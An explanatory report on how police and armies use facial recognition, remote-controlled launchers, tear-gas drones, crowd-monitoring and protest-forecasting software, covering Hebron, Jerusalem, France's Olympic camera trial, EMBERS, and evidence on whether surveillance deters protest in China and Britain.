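Israel's army has occupied the West Bank since 1967. Palestinians there do not vote in Israeli elections, so they have much less say over the cameras and weapons around them than Londoners have over their police. Soldiers have scanned faces in the city of Hebron since about 2020, and in 2022 the army mounted remote-controlled launchers over two places where Palestinians often confront soldiers. There is good evidence of how the scanning works, but much less of how the launchers have performed.

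### Blue Wolf and Red Wolf in Hebron

A 1997 agreement left part of Hebron, known as H2, under full Israeli control. About 33,000 Palestinians live there alongside some 800 Israeli settlers, whom Israeli soldiers protect.

Soldiers who stopped a Palestinian used to call a control room, where an operator looked the person up in Wolf Pack, a database with a profile of almost every Palestinian in the West Bank, including photographs, family details and a security rating. People could wait a long time for the answer. According to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), a phone app called Blue Wolf removed the need to call. A soldier photographs someone's face, and the app looks for a match in a smaller version of the database. The screen then turns yellow if the soldier should detain the person, red if the soldier should arrest them, or green if the soldier should let them pass.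 Blue Wolf is officer-initiated facial recognition, like the app that American immigration agents use, but it gives the soldier an instruction as well as an identity.

Much of this comes from a Washington Post investigation carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), which drew on the accounts of six former soldiers and a screenshot of the app. All six had spoken to Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans who oppose the occupation, and some had also spoken to the newspaper. In 2020, commanders had units compete to photograph the most Palestinians, with prizes such as a night off. One former soldier said his unit was expected to take at least 1,500 pictures a week. Children tended to pose, while older women often resisted. By late 2021 the push for new pictures had slowed, but soldiers were still using the app to identify people.

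At checkpoints, Red Wolf's cameras photograph each person who enters the turnstiles, and its software compares the face with stored records before the person shows any document. A commander who served in Hebron told Breaking the Silence that a regular passer-by would already be "lit green" on the computer. If the software did not recognise a face, the soldier could attach an identity number to the new picture. Amnesty reports that two other soldiers independently confirmed the account. Soldiers who did this were probably adding labelled photographs to the database rather than changing the neural network, although Amnesty describes it as training the algorithm. The added photographs would be enough for the software to recognise the person next time.

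Checkpoints, like university gates, suit facial recognition better than marches do, so false matches should be rarer, but missed matches may matter more. If the software failed on one crossing in a hundred, it would fail to recognise a resident who crossed twice a day about seven times a year. A soldier can check an identity card instead, but Amnesty says the system may refuse entry to people it does not recognise. Settlers use other roads that bypass these checkpoints.

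The army has acknowledged parts of this. In June 2021 an online brochure invited recruits to join a platoon that "will turn you into a Blue Wolf", and the army has publicised its "Hebron Smart City" network of cameras and sensors. It told the Post that such work was part of fighting terrorism and improving Palestinians' quality of life, but refused to discuss its capabilities. It responded to Amnesty's findings by calling its operations necessary for security and intelligence, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. The security and quality-of-life reasons both have some substance. A wave of stabbings of soldiers and settlers began in 2015, and the commander who described Red Wolf said it made crossing quicker "in theory". But quicker crossings would not require photographing children in a contest. The army has published no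 match threshold, error rates or arrest figures, whereas London's police publish such figures for every deployment.

The soldiers' accounts mostly concern patrols and checkpoints, so the link with protest is indirect, but a former soldier told Amnesty that troops can also consult Wolf Pack while dispersing protests. A member of Youth Against Settlements, a Palestinian activist group in Hebron, said soldiers expelled about ten of its members from the area whenever they recognised them. The activist said soldiers' behaviour changed as soon as they had scanned a face. In a small, closed district, expelling recognised activists may prevent a demonstration more effectively than identifying the participants later.

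In 2022 soldiers arrested the group's best-known member, Issa Amro, and took him in handcuffs to an abandoned house, where one threatened to kill him, according to Amnesty International's *Surveillance stifles activism*. That October the army raided the group's offices and declared them a closed military zone. Nearby cameras were pointed at the offices. These events show how soldiers treat known activists, but they would hardly have needed an app to identify Amro, who was already well known in Hebron.

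### Cameras at East Jerusalem's protest sites

Israeli police watch the Old City of Jerusalem through a camera system called Mabat 2000. Four surveillance towers now surround the square at Damascus Gate, a main entrance to the Old City where Palestinians have often started protests. Amnesty's researchers estimated that they passed one or two cameras every five metres as they walked in the area.

Protesters in Jerusalem's Old City have once forced the authorities to remove cameras. In July 2017, after gunmen killed two Israeli police officers, the authorities put metal detectors at the entrances to the al-Aqsa mosque compound. Worshippers refused to pass through them and held a sit-in outside. On 25 July the authorities replaced the detectors with smart cameras, which protesters rejected as another means of control. The sit-in ended two days later, after the authorities removed the cameras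 too. Amnesty reports that the authorities have since added more cameras around Damascus Gate.

Amnesty says that Mabat 2000 can recognise faces and lets the police identify protesters. The evidence that it can recognise faces is fairly good. Plans from 2017 included facial recognition and watchlists, and in 2015 a police commander claimed a 95% identification rate, though he didn't say what he was measuring. Evidence that police have used it on a particular crowd is thinner. In May 2022, after renewed protests at al-Aqsa, a video that Amnesty verified showed one officer restraining a Palestinian man while another, holding a tablet, asked him to take off his cap. That looks like a face scan, but the second officer could have been taking a photograph or comparing him with a picture by eye.

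During clashes at al-Aqsa in May 2021, the security agency Shin Bet tracked mobile phones and sent threatening text messages to Palestinian protesters, much as the Iranian authorities did in December 2025. Israel's attorney general upheld the tracking in 2022, according to Worthy News' *Israel upholds use of surveillance technology on protesters*.

### Demonstrations inside Israel

In June 2022 Jerusalem police asked to use live facial recognition at the city's Pride march after a man sent death threats to an organiser and a lawmaker. The request failed because it was too broad. Police denied using the technology and sent thousands of officers instead. More than 7,000 people marched. Haaretz inferred that the police would not have asked unless they had the technology ready, according to Biometric Update's *Jerusalem Police blocked from facial recognition use at Pride March*.

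The law has changed little since then. In 2023 the government backed a bill that would have let a police officer place facial recognition cameras at demonstrations, according to The Forward's *Israeli government pushes bill for facial recognition surveillance cameras in public spaces*. An amendment to the police law that took effect in January 2024 covered cameras that recognise objects, such as number plates, but not faces. In March 2025 Zvika Fogel, a member of Israel's parliament, submitted a bill to add facial recognition.

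Fogel's bill would allow live and retrospective face searches to prevent or solve serious crimes, protect public safety, find missing people and enforce orders banning someone from a public place. Police could put a person on the live watchlist only if they had specific information that it was necessary. They would have to delete retrospective matches from the camera system within 72 hours. But police officers would approve the cameras themselves, and after the first year a senior officer could keep extending a camera's use by three months at a time. The police would report the cameras' locations only in secret. The bill adds no rule for demonstrations, and police could use the power to enforce banning orders against protesters they have barred from a site. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Is Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology a Pandora's Box?* objects that such cameras could discourage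 people from exercising their political rights.

Police are buying equipment before they have permission to use it. Blau and Dolev (2026), in *Revealed*, an investigation for the Israeli news site Shomrim, found that police had connected 6,641 cameras to one network by the end of 2024 and planned to add about 5,000 more. About 2,500 of the cameras are in Jerusalem. The specifications call for cameras that can recognise at least 30 people in one image and check them against lists, which the law still did not authorise in February 2026. Israel applies its own law in East Jerusalem, so the lack of authorisation should also limit Mabat 2000, whatever its software can do.

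Officers also identify protesters from ordinary photographs. Until September 2020, a police protocol barred them from photographing protesters except in unusual circumstances. Since the police scrapped it, officers have photographed people at peaceful vigils with their own phones, shared the pictures on WhatsApp and used them to pick people out for detention or removal, according to *Police Photography of Protesters* (2024) by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI). ACRI asked the Supreme Court in November 2024 to forbid this. Its objection does not depend on facial recognition, but a large store of labelled protest photographs would become far more useful to police if parliament passed a bill like Fogel's.

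### What the launchers do

In September 2022 the newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had installed a remote-controlled launcher over the checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron. Two more launchers stood on a guard tower above al-Aroub, a refugee camp north of the city, when the Associated Press visited that autumn. The systems, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped rounds, which are heavy projectiles with a foam nose.

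The agency's report, which Ynetnews published as *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, is the most detailed public account of the al-Aroub launchers. That report and Haaretz's support the following division of work.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Watch the crowd through the launcher's camera | a soldier inside the guard tower |
| Choose a person and the type of ammunition | the soldier |
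| Follow that person and keep the launcher aimed, if necessary at one part of the body | the software |
| Allow for wind, distance and movement | the software |
| Order the shot by pressing a button | the soldier |
| Choose the exact moment of firing | probably the software, once it has finished its calculations |

It is unclear exactly how the launcher fires. Soldiers can fire "at a touch of a button", but the system fires only after its algorithms have assessed the shot. Both could be true if the button authorizes the shot and the software then waits for a good moment. If so, the launcher is more automated than a remote-controlled gun, but a person still decides whether to shoot and whom.

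Several accounts made the machine sound more independent than this. The OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an entry labelled "AI generated" in a database of AI incidents, describes a system that "autonomously tracks and fires". The reporting supports autonomous tracking after a soldier has chosen a target, but not autonomous firing. "Machine gun" is also misleading for a device that the army said would fire crowd-control rounds. Smart Shooter's marketing may have added to the confusion. Proto Thema's *Israel pilots robotic machine gun at West Bank checkpoint* (2022) quotes the company calling its product "an automatic targeting and firing system".

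The evidence that a soldier always decides whether to fire comes from the army and from Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, who said there is always "a man in the loop". People in the camp cannot check this. Kamel Abu Hishesh, a student in al-Aroub, called the launcher faster than the soldiers, and other residents said it fired without warning. Because software holds the aim, the launcher could be expected to be fast even with a soldier deciding, but that speed may leave the soldier very little time to reconsider.

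The army also changed its description of the ammunition. In response to the Haaretz article, which AURDIP reposted as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, it first said it was considering the system for approved crowd-control methods, which excluded live fire. It then clarified that the Hebron pilot would use only sponge-tipped rounds. But witnesses in al-Aroub described sponge-tipped rounds and large amounts of tear gas.

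### Precision, distance and injury

The army argues that the launchers make force safer for both sides. It says that soldiers are out of reach of stones and firebombs, that commanders can supervise them better, and that the software helps soldiers hit "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid bystanders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agrees that better aim and less emotion could reduce violence.

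Injury records partly support the argument about aim. Haaretz reported several serious injuries from sponge-tipped rounds in Israel and the West Bank. *Israel using Palestinians as lab rats with AI-powered gun at checkpoint*, a report by the activist outlet ZNetwork, says Palestinians have lost eyes to such rounds and some have been killed. In a 2017 review of medical studies from several countries, Rohini Haar and colleagues counted 1,984 people injured by rubber, plastic and similar rounds in crowd control. Of these, 53 died and 300 had permanent disabilities. Hits to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths and four fifths of the disabilities. These figures overstate the danger of a single shot, because people with bruises seldom go to hospital, and they cover many types of round. But if most of the worst injuries come from hits to the head, a launcher that reliably hit legs would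 prevent many of them.

That benefit depends on the soldier's choices. Mor said that operators can lock on to specific body parts, and neither she nor the army has said that the software prevents them from targeting the head. Better aim also can't correct a bad decision to shoot, such as targeting a bystander or someone who has already dropped a stone. The software also can't fully predict how a crowd will move. A round travelling at 80 metres a second takes about 0.6 seconds to cover 50 metres, long enough for a running person to move two or three metres into its path.

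The argument about precision hardly applies to tear gas. Software can put a canister in the right place, but the gas then drifts with the wind. Residents of al-Aroub said the launchers had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper, said people had learned to keep their doors and windows shut.

Distance may also make soldiers readier to fire. Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch called the launchers part of a slide toward "digital dehumanization". Amro worried that the machine could fail or be hacked above a street where hundreds of people pass, and he objected to the army testing it on civilians. His last objection is hard to answer, because the army called the deployment a pilot and the people beneath it had no say in taking part.

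The army could settle much of this by comparing the number of rounds fired, the number and type of injuries, and where rounds hit people, either before and after installing the launchers or between similar sites with and without them. It does not seem to have published such a comparison. In 2022 it declined to discuss plans for other sites, and there is no clear public record of whether the pilot expanded, ended or became routine.

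### Tear gas from drones

Drones can drop tear gas on people whom ground launchers cannot reach. Israeli forces were the first to use them widely, in 2018, when Palestinians held weekly protests along Gaza's border fence. According to *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights, a foreign correspondent saw a drone drop gas about 500 metres inside Gaza, over a tent of women and children who were not protesting. A UN commission of inquiry found that a drone had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital. Soldiers also fired live ammunition at those protests, killing about 200 Palestinians, so the drones did not simply replace more dangerous weapons.

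Police then adopted the drones inside Israel. Haaretz reported in 2021 that police were already using them on demonstrators there, but the two groups date the adoption to January 2022, when officers used them on a protest by Bedouin citizens in the Negev desert. In April and May 2022, police dropped gas on crowds in the al-Aqsa compound while responding to riots there. Photographs showed worshippers, including children and elderly people, running in all directions.

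The drone carries a camera and several gas capsules, which the operator can release one at a time or together. Published descriptions don't suggest that software chooses where to drop them. The main safety problems are physical. Ignoring air resistance, a capsule dropped from 20 metres would hit the ground at about 70 kilometres an hour, and the operator cannot steer it after release. Gas fired from the ground usually comes from the police line, so people know which way to run, but a drone can drop gas behind or into the middle of a crowd. This can leave people without an obvious way out, and a panicking crowd can crush people.

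In India, police in Haryana state also dropped tear gas from drones in February 2024, on farmers marching towards Delhi to demand legally guaranteed crop prices. Police had blocked the highway at Shambhu, on the border with Punjab, and used the drones as farmers tried to break through the barriers. The authorities said they had to stop the march to keep order, and some protesters threw stones. Farmers flew kites to try to tangle the drones' rotors. Officials in Punjab objected that Haryana's drones had crossed into their state. Drones make this legal problem more likely because police can send them across a border without crossing it themselves.

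### The Taser drone and the limits of automation

Axon, the American company that makes Taser electric shock weapons, proposed putting one on a drone in June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Remote operators would use drones kept in schools and other buildings to stop mass shootings. Axon's own AI ethics board had voted 8 to 4 a few weeks earlier against even a small trial with police, and nine of its 12 members resigned when the company announced the idea anyway. Rick Smith, the chief executive, paused the project within days but did not renounce it. There is no public record of police using such a drone on a demonstration, but the board worried that police would find other uses for a weapon that lets them apply force remotely.

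No fully automated firing at a protest has been documented in any of these cases. A soldier chooses the target of Smart Shooter's launcher and permits the shot, and a human operator releases gas from a drone. Scharre warned that without international norms it is only a matter of time before such systems use deadly force. Making the launchers at al-Aroub fire without a soldier's approval would probably take only a small technical change, because the software already follows a person and calculates the shot. People in the camp would have no way of telling that a soldier was no longer approving each shot.

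## Software that counts crowds and forecasts protests

Police also use software that monitors crowds, or is meant to forecast them, without recognising faces. It can measure how tightly people are packed if the cameras are well placed. It is partly possible to forecast unrest in a city. Nobody has shown that software can predict which person will protest or turn violent, although police in China have bought a product for that purpose.

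### Counting heads and mapping density

The simplest way to count a crowd by camera is to have a neural network find and count each head or body. This works when people are spread out, but in a dense crowd heads hide one another, so engineers usually train the network to produce a density map instead. They replace each marked head in the training photographs with a small blur whose values add up to one. The sum over any area of the network's map then estimates the number of people there, even where no single head is distinct.

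A safety warning depends on the number of people per square metre, so somebody must also tell the software how much ground each part of the picture covers. If the camera turns or zooms, that calibration is no longer correct.

Crowd safety specialists generally start to worry at about five people per square metre. At six or seven, people can no longer choose where they move, and a push travels through the crowd in a wave. Changes in how a crowd moves also give a warning. Dirk Helbing and colleagues studied video of a 2006 crush that killed hundreds of pilgrims near Mecca, and found that the steady flow had broken into stop-and-go waves and then into turbulence before people died.

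A warning saves lives only if somebody acts on it. In Seoul in October 2022, callers began warning the police about a dangerous crowd in the Itaewon district more than three hours before a crush there killed 159 people. Software could hardly have warned the police any earlier.

Measuring the size of a march is a different problem, because people join and leave along the way. A density map shows how many people are present at one moment, but finding the total requires counting everyone who passes a line. At the Hong Kong march of 1 July 2019, the researchers Paul Yip, Edwin Chow and Raymond Wong used cameras on footbridges and software that tracked people walking underneath, and arrived at a total of 265,000. The organisers had said 550,000 and the police 190,000. Counts like this can help protesters as well as police, since no one has to take either side's number on trust.

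### France's Olympic cameras

The French trial is the best public test of crowd software used by police. A law passed in May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, let police and transport companies run software on live video to detect eight kinds of event. The national railway, SNCF, had good reason to want the software, since it had about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

The law allowed the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. Political marches did not qualify, so police could not lawfully use it on demonstrations. The law also banned facial recognition, any other biometric identification, and links to other personal data. The software could draw an operator's attention to a camera but could not be the sole basis for any decision about a person. A prefect, the state's local representative,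 had to authorise each use, for a month at most. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the trial with reservations, including that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it lapse (Conseil constitutionnel, *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023*, 2023).

Parliament also set up an independent committee, the Comité d'évaluation, to assess the results. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

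| Type of alert | Where and when | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Too many people in one place | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 |
| Too many people in one place | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |
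| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 |
| Weapon | Cannes | no total given | many |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police | dropped during set-up | many during set-up |

The software reported puddles, benches and seated homeless people as abandoned luggage. Car headlights and illuminated signs set off fire alerts. In Cannes it mistook people scratching their noses for gunmen, and at first overlooked guns that police officers were carrying. It did better at the Christmas market, where it picked out soldiers' rifles and a blunt toy sword won at a stall.

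About nine in ten density alerts were correct, but operators had often set the threshold high to avoid a flood of alarms, for example at more than ten people packed at over five per square metre. The software produced no density alerts at the Cannes film festival under such settings. The Paris police found that people in a tight crowd were hard to count from high-mounted cameras, while cameras too close to the crowd could not capture whole bodies.

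Nobody knows how many dangerous situations the software missed. Finding out would have required having people watch the same video or staging incidents. The committee asked for such tests but got few. After difficulties at the Gare de Lyon, a Paris railway station, on 30 July 2024, SNCF found that none of the cameras set to detect crowding there had been in a position to see it.

Alerts for sudden crowd movement would matter most to police at a protest, but there is the least evidence on how well they work. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it had no such alerts during the Olympics. SNCF found that groups walking calmly in the same direction could trigger one. The committee found that the software worked better in corridors and stations than in the open, and worse in rain and darkness. A march through city streets would therefore be a harder test than most of those in the trial.

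Correct alerts rarely led anyone to act. During the Olympics, RATP staff passed 14 of 1,569 correct alerts to the security control room. The Paris police said 55 of their alerts had led the command room to act. The Comité d'évaluation, however, credits the software with helping police intervene in only one situation they would otherwise have missed, an intrusion at the rowing venue outside Paris. At the Cannes festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, about two a minute, and none required sending an officer.

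The Games were a poor place to show the software's value because the streets were already full of police. The alerts might help more at a quiet station at night. That supports using them to detect trespassers on railway tracks, where the committee found them most useful, but it does little to support crowd alerts, since officers are usually present where crowds gather.

### Extending the trial

Supporters and opponents both found evidence for their views in these results. *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (Dumortier, 2026) reports that members of parliament who reviewed the Games agreed with the committee that the cameras had not contributed significantly to the event's security. In a 2025 review, the French Sénat considered the results too patchy to justify either keeping or dropping the system, and saw reasons to extend the trial. The committee had found that the trial, as run, did not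 infringe civil liberties.

The government had already tried to extend the trial beyond its original end date of 31 March 2025 through a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no connection with the original bill, without ruling on the cameras themselves, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, recounts. A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics then revived the trial until 2027. In the debate on that law, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), one opponent objected that some cities already used such software unlawfully.

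The latest extension is part of a public order law known as RIPOST. The article containing it had dropped out of the bill, and the government tabled an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to restore it, with an end date of 31 December 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of the law in August 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), police may now also use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether or not an event is taking place. Each authorisation can last three months and is renewable while the threat persists. A ministerial order will list the places, but it had not appeared by early September.

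The 2023 law tied the cameras to events, which kept them away from marches. Once they are tied to places, they could film a march that passes a listed building. The law does not make demonstrations a ground for using the software, and the trial has banned facial recognition from the start. But police have wanted wider use for some time. Officers in Paris told the committee that the tool might be more useful for public order work, such as when a march suddenly changes direction. Railway staff wanted it to search for individuals in real time.

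Crowd monitoring in Hong Kong's SmartView network and density estimates from Delhi's Safe City cameras have had no comparable public evaluation. Both also run alongside facial recognition, which the French law kept separate from crowd monitoring.

### Forecasting unrest

The best documented attempt to forecast protest is EMBERS, which a team led by Naren Ramakrishnan at Virginia Tech built with funding from the research agency of the US intelligence services. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) describes a system that had been issuing forecasts for ten Latin American countries around the clock since November 2012. It drew on tweets, news, blogs and economic data. Several models produced warnings separately, and another program merged duplicates and discarded weak ones. The team could set that program to produce fewer false alarms or to miss fewer events.

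Each warning gave a date, a place, the kind of protest and the group likely to take part. MITRE, a non-profit contractor to the US government, compared the warnings with protests that newspapers later reported. Warnings came almost nine days ahead on average. About 70% of them matched a real event (the system's precision), and about 80% of recorded events had a matching warning (its recall). The system also forecast the rise and fall in incidents during Brazil's June 2013 protests.

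These numbers are less impressive than they look, because protest in Latin America is common. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) reports hundreds of events a month across the countries covered. If protests occur at random in a capital and average three a week, someone who predicts at least one every week will be right 95% of the time. EMBERS did beat simple forecasts based on past frequency. The 2016 paper separates regular protests from rare or significant ones, which a government would most want to know about, and reports the events the system missed as well as its successes.

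Forecasting systems work partly because organisers announce protests in advance. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), which tests a system for forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia, reviews an earlier study of Twitter during the Egyptian uprising. In that study, a rise in posts explicitly anticipating a protest predicted one, but general political talk did not. A system that detects such posts is mostly picking up plans already made public, though this is still useful to police deciding how many officers to deploy.

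Forecasts based on slower-moving causes are less specific. The economists Sandile Hlatshwayo and Chris Redl trained a model on hundreds of indicators to predict whether a country would have unrest in the following year, and it was right about two thirds of the time. The most reliable predictors were past unrest, food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones. A finance ministry might use these forecasts, but they can't help police plan for a particular day.

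Recent work adds language models. The Bolivian study describes a shift towards systems that use ordinary statistics for regular patterns, such as seasonal ones, and software that reads text to try to explain the rest. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compares models forecasting only from what they learned in training with models that also receive recent reports. It covers violent conflict rather than protest, but the distinction applies to both. A model's training data may already include the outcome of an event that happened before training ended, so a fair test needs later events, which EMBERS used from the start.

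### Dataminr's alerts in 2020

Much of what police buy as early warning detects events rather than forecasting them. Dataminr, a New York company with privileged access to Twitter's full stream of posts, uses software and human staff to find newsworthy posts and alert clients. In July 2020 The Intercept reported, based on documents and interviews, that the company had alerted police forces to the locations and activities of protests that followed George Floyd's murder, including some peaceful gatherings.

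Twitter's rules forbade using its data for surveillance. Dataminr said it was not conducting surveillance, only passing on news from public posts to emergency services. This defence has some merit, since fire brigades also need to know when a street is full of people. But the alerts covered far more than one officer scrolling through Twitter would have seen, and people posting from a march probably didn't expect to be informing the police. The alerts are good evidence that software can find a protest within minutes of someone mentioning it, but not that it can predict which protests will become violent.

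### Predicting the person

In China, people with a grievance against local officials can petition higher authorities, and many travel to Beijing to do it. Local officials often try to stop them, because the trip exposes their failings. In 2022 The New York Times reported that police in Tianjin had bought software that collects data on petitioners and scores how likely each one is to travel to the capital. According to a procurement document, the data would later be used to train machine learning models. One veteran petitioner, Zhang Yuqiao, told the newspaper that he switched off his phone, paid in cash and bought train tickets to places he wasn't going.

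The purchase shows that police wanted such predictions, but not that the scores are accurate, and the way police use the scores makes their accuracy very hard to check. Suppose, for illustration, that a city has 20,000 known petitioners, 200 of whom will set out for Beijing in a given month. If the software correctly flags 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it produces 160 correct flags and 990 wrong ones. Only about 14% of the people flagged would have been going to Beijing.

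If police stop nobody, they can count who travels and discover this. If they stop all 1,150, nobody on the list reaches Beijing, so the result looks the same whether 160 of them or all 1,150 had planned to go. Officers may well record every stop as a petition prevented, and a model trained on those records would reproduce its own predictions. The only visible errors would be the 40 people who travelled without being flagged, which would push police towards flagging more people.

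EMBERS's forecasts could be checked against newspaper reports of whether a protest had taken place. Moscow police, by contrast, made preventive detentions based on lists and face matches rather than a score, and held people on their way to the theatre or the doctor. Once an officer has taken someone off a train, no one can tell whether that person would have gone on to a protest.

A police force could test such a system by secretly recording its scores for some months without acting on them, or by leaving a random share of the flagged people alone. Either test would show how many of them actually travel. Authorities who believe that each trip is a danger have little desire to run either test, and the people flagged cannot demand one. No such test appears to be public for software that predicts individual protesters or for software meant to identify who in a crowd will turn violent.

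## Does it deter people from protesting?

Cameras can reduce protest even if no software predicts who will go, because people who expect police to recognise them may stay at home. This chilling effect is hard to observe because people who stay at home leave no record. Police can also identify and punish people after a protest, or detain them on the way to one, which leaves arrest reports and court files. People who are determined to protest may hide their faces, do without leaders or move online. A fall in the number of protests could come from any of these.

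### Police purchases and unrest in China

The main statistical study is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and two other economists. They searched about three million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found some 28,000 between police or other security bodies and facial recognition companies. They matched these by prefecture (an administrative area, usually a city and its surroundings) with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database built on news reports.

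Prefectures with more unrest in one quarter bought more facial recognition in the next. A simple comparison of prefectures is therefore misleading, because those with more of the software may have more unrest even if the software suppresses it.

The economists used the weather to get round this problem. Local conditions such as thunder or rain hardly predict unrest in China by themselves, but on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, they help to predict whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. Police purchases cannot change the weather, so the economists could use it to isolate differences in unrest that the purchases had not caused. A statistical procedure picked the most useful predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. The economists then checked whether the same weather-related conditions for unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had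 already bought more software.

Favourable weather raised unrest less in prefectures with more police software. The researchers measured everything in standard deviations, a unit for how much prefectures and quarters typically differ. With an average stock of software, one unit of more favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 units. With a stock one unit above average, it raised unrest by 0.69 units. The researchers repeated the test with other things a prefecture might have more of.

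| What the prefecture had more of | Change in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | down by about a quarter |
| Police facial recognition and surveillance cameras together | down by more than half |
| Surveillance cameras alone | no clear change |
| Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies | no clear change |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | no clear change |

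The last two rows make it less likely that the result simply reflects well-run local governments or places that tightened security after earlier trouble. The row for cameras alone suggests that recognising people matters more than filming them.

The software reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by a quarter, but this does not mean that it reduced unrest by a quarter. In average weather, prefectures had more unrest when their combined stock of software and cameras was larger, probably because police buy equipment where they expect trouble. The estimate for software alone is only borderline significant in its simplest version, but is firmer when the economists allow for population.

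The data have limits too. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott, although the results were similar for each type. The study counts events rather than people, so a march that shrank from 5,000 to 500 would still count as one. It assumes a contract was for facial recognition based on the seller, and it has no record of how police used what they bought.

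Prefectures that bought more software may also have tightened other controls. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises research by the sociologist Han Zhang on 51,611 Chinese contracts. Zhang found that protests also fell in cities that digitally monitored their grid workers, the neighbourhood staff who watch households and settle disputes. These workers carry phones that track their patrols, and they must upload photographs as proof. Beraja and colleagues checked that police hiring did not explain their result, but that check did not cover grid workers, who are not police officers. Guo's *Under Watchful Eyes* (2024) found that complaints were less likely to turn into unrest where there were more grid workers, while more cameras made no difference. Some of the effect credited to software may therefore be due to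 grid workers.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, combines data on 136,330 protests in China with a map of cameras drawn from 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved a block or two away. The paper argues that facial recognition mainly helps the authorities reach organisers before a protest grows. If so, much of the fall in China came from the authorities stopping people who still wanted to protest, not from a chilling effect. The evidence shows only an association, but it fits the weather results, and police in the Moscow metro openly stopped people in much the same way.

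### What people say they would do

Survey experiments can isolate fear of identification better than counts of protests can. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) describes a March 2019 experiment with 539 students at two Chinese universities. They all read that a university had moved students into worse dormitories without a refund, and that some students planned to complain online to the education ministry. One group then read that the university was monitoring students digitally, another that it used informers, and the rest that it would not know who took part.

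Digital monitoring lowered students' willingness to join by 0.28 on a four-point scale, from an average of about 2.3. It had a larger effect on how many others they expected to join. On average, students thought about 44% of their hall would take part, and monitoring lowered that by about 16 percentage points. Xu's analysis suggests that this drop in expected turnout was the main reason students were less willing to join. Surveillance could therefore deter people who are not afraid themselves but think others are.

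That mechanism may not hold for a real march. In an experiment on Hong Kong's annual 1 July march in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told students how many of their peers planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they expected became less likely to attend, perhaps because they felt less needed. Xu's scenario also reminded everyone that the university might punish participants, so it tested identification and punishment together.

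In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, surveyed over a thousand Londoners about live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update. Fewer than one in five said they might stay away from events where police were using it, according to extracts from the panel's report on the artists' website a-n. The share was 38% among people aged 16 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 and over. Asian, Black and mixed-race respondents were also more likely to say they might stay away. In separate interviews, some people said they would be more likely to attend because they would feel safer.

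The answers had changed little by January 2025, when the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales. Two thirds said the cameras would not affect whether they entered a public area. Another 17% would consider avoiding it or spending less time there, 4% would avoid it completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. The question was about public places in general, not protests. Young people were again the most wary, and many marches draw heavily on them, so the average may understate the effect on a march.

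Several recent experiments measured whether people support scanning, but not whether it would deter them from protesting. In late 2022 David Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 Americans about a system that could identify people at unauthorised protests. About 41% approved, according to Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022*, and approval was 33% among those under 30 and 51% among those over 60. Guo found that Chinese respondents became more supportive of surveillance after reading that it helps to care for children and the elderly.

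People often act differently from what they say in surveys. It is easy to say that you would stay away from a protest, and you cannot avoid cameras you have not heard of. In the Home Office survey, only 11% of those who knew that police used the technology had heard of its use in their own area. Any deterrent effect may also wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that people in China comply less over time as they get used to surveillance and revise their view of the risks. But someone who ignores a camera while shopping may still worry about it on the way to a march.

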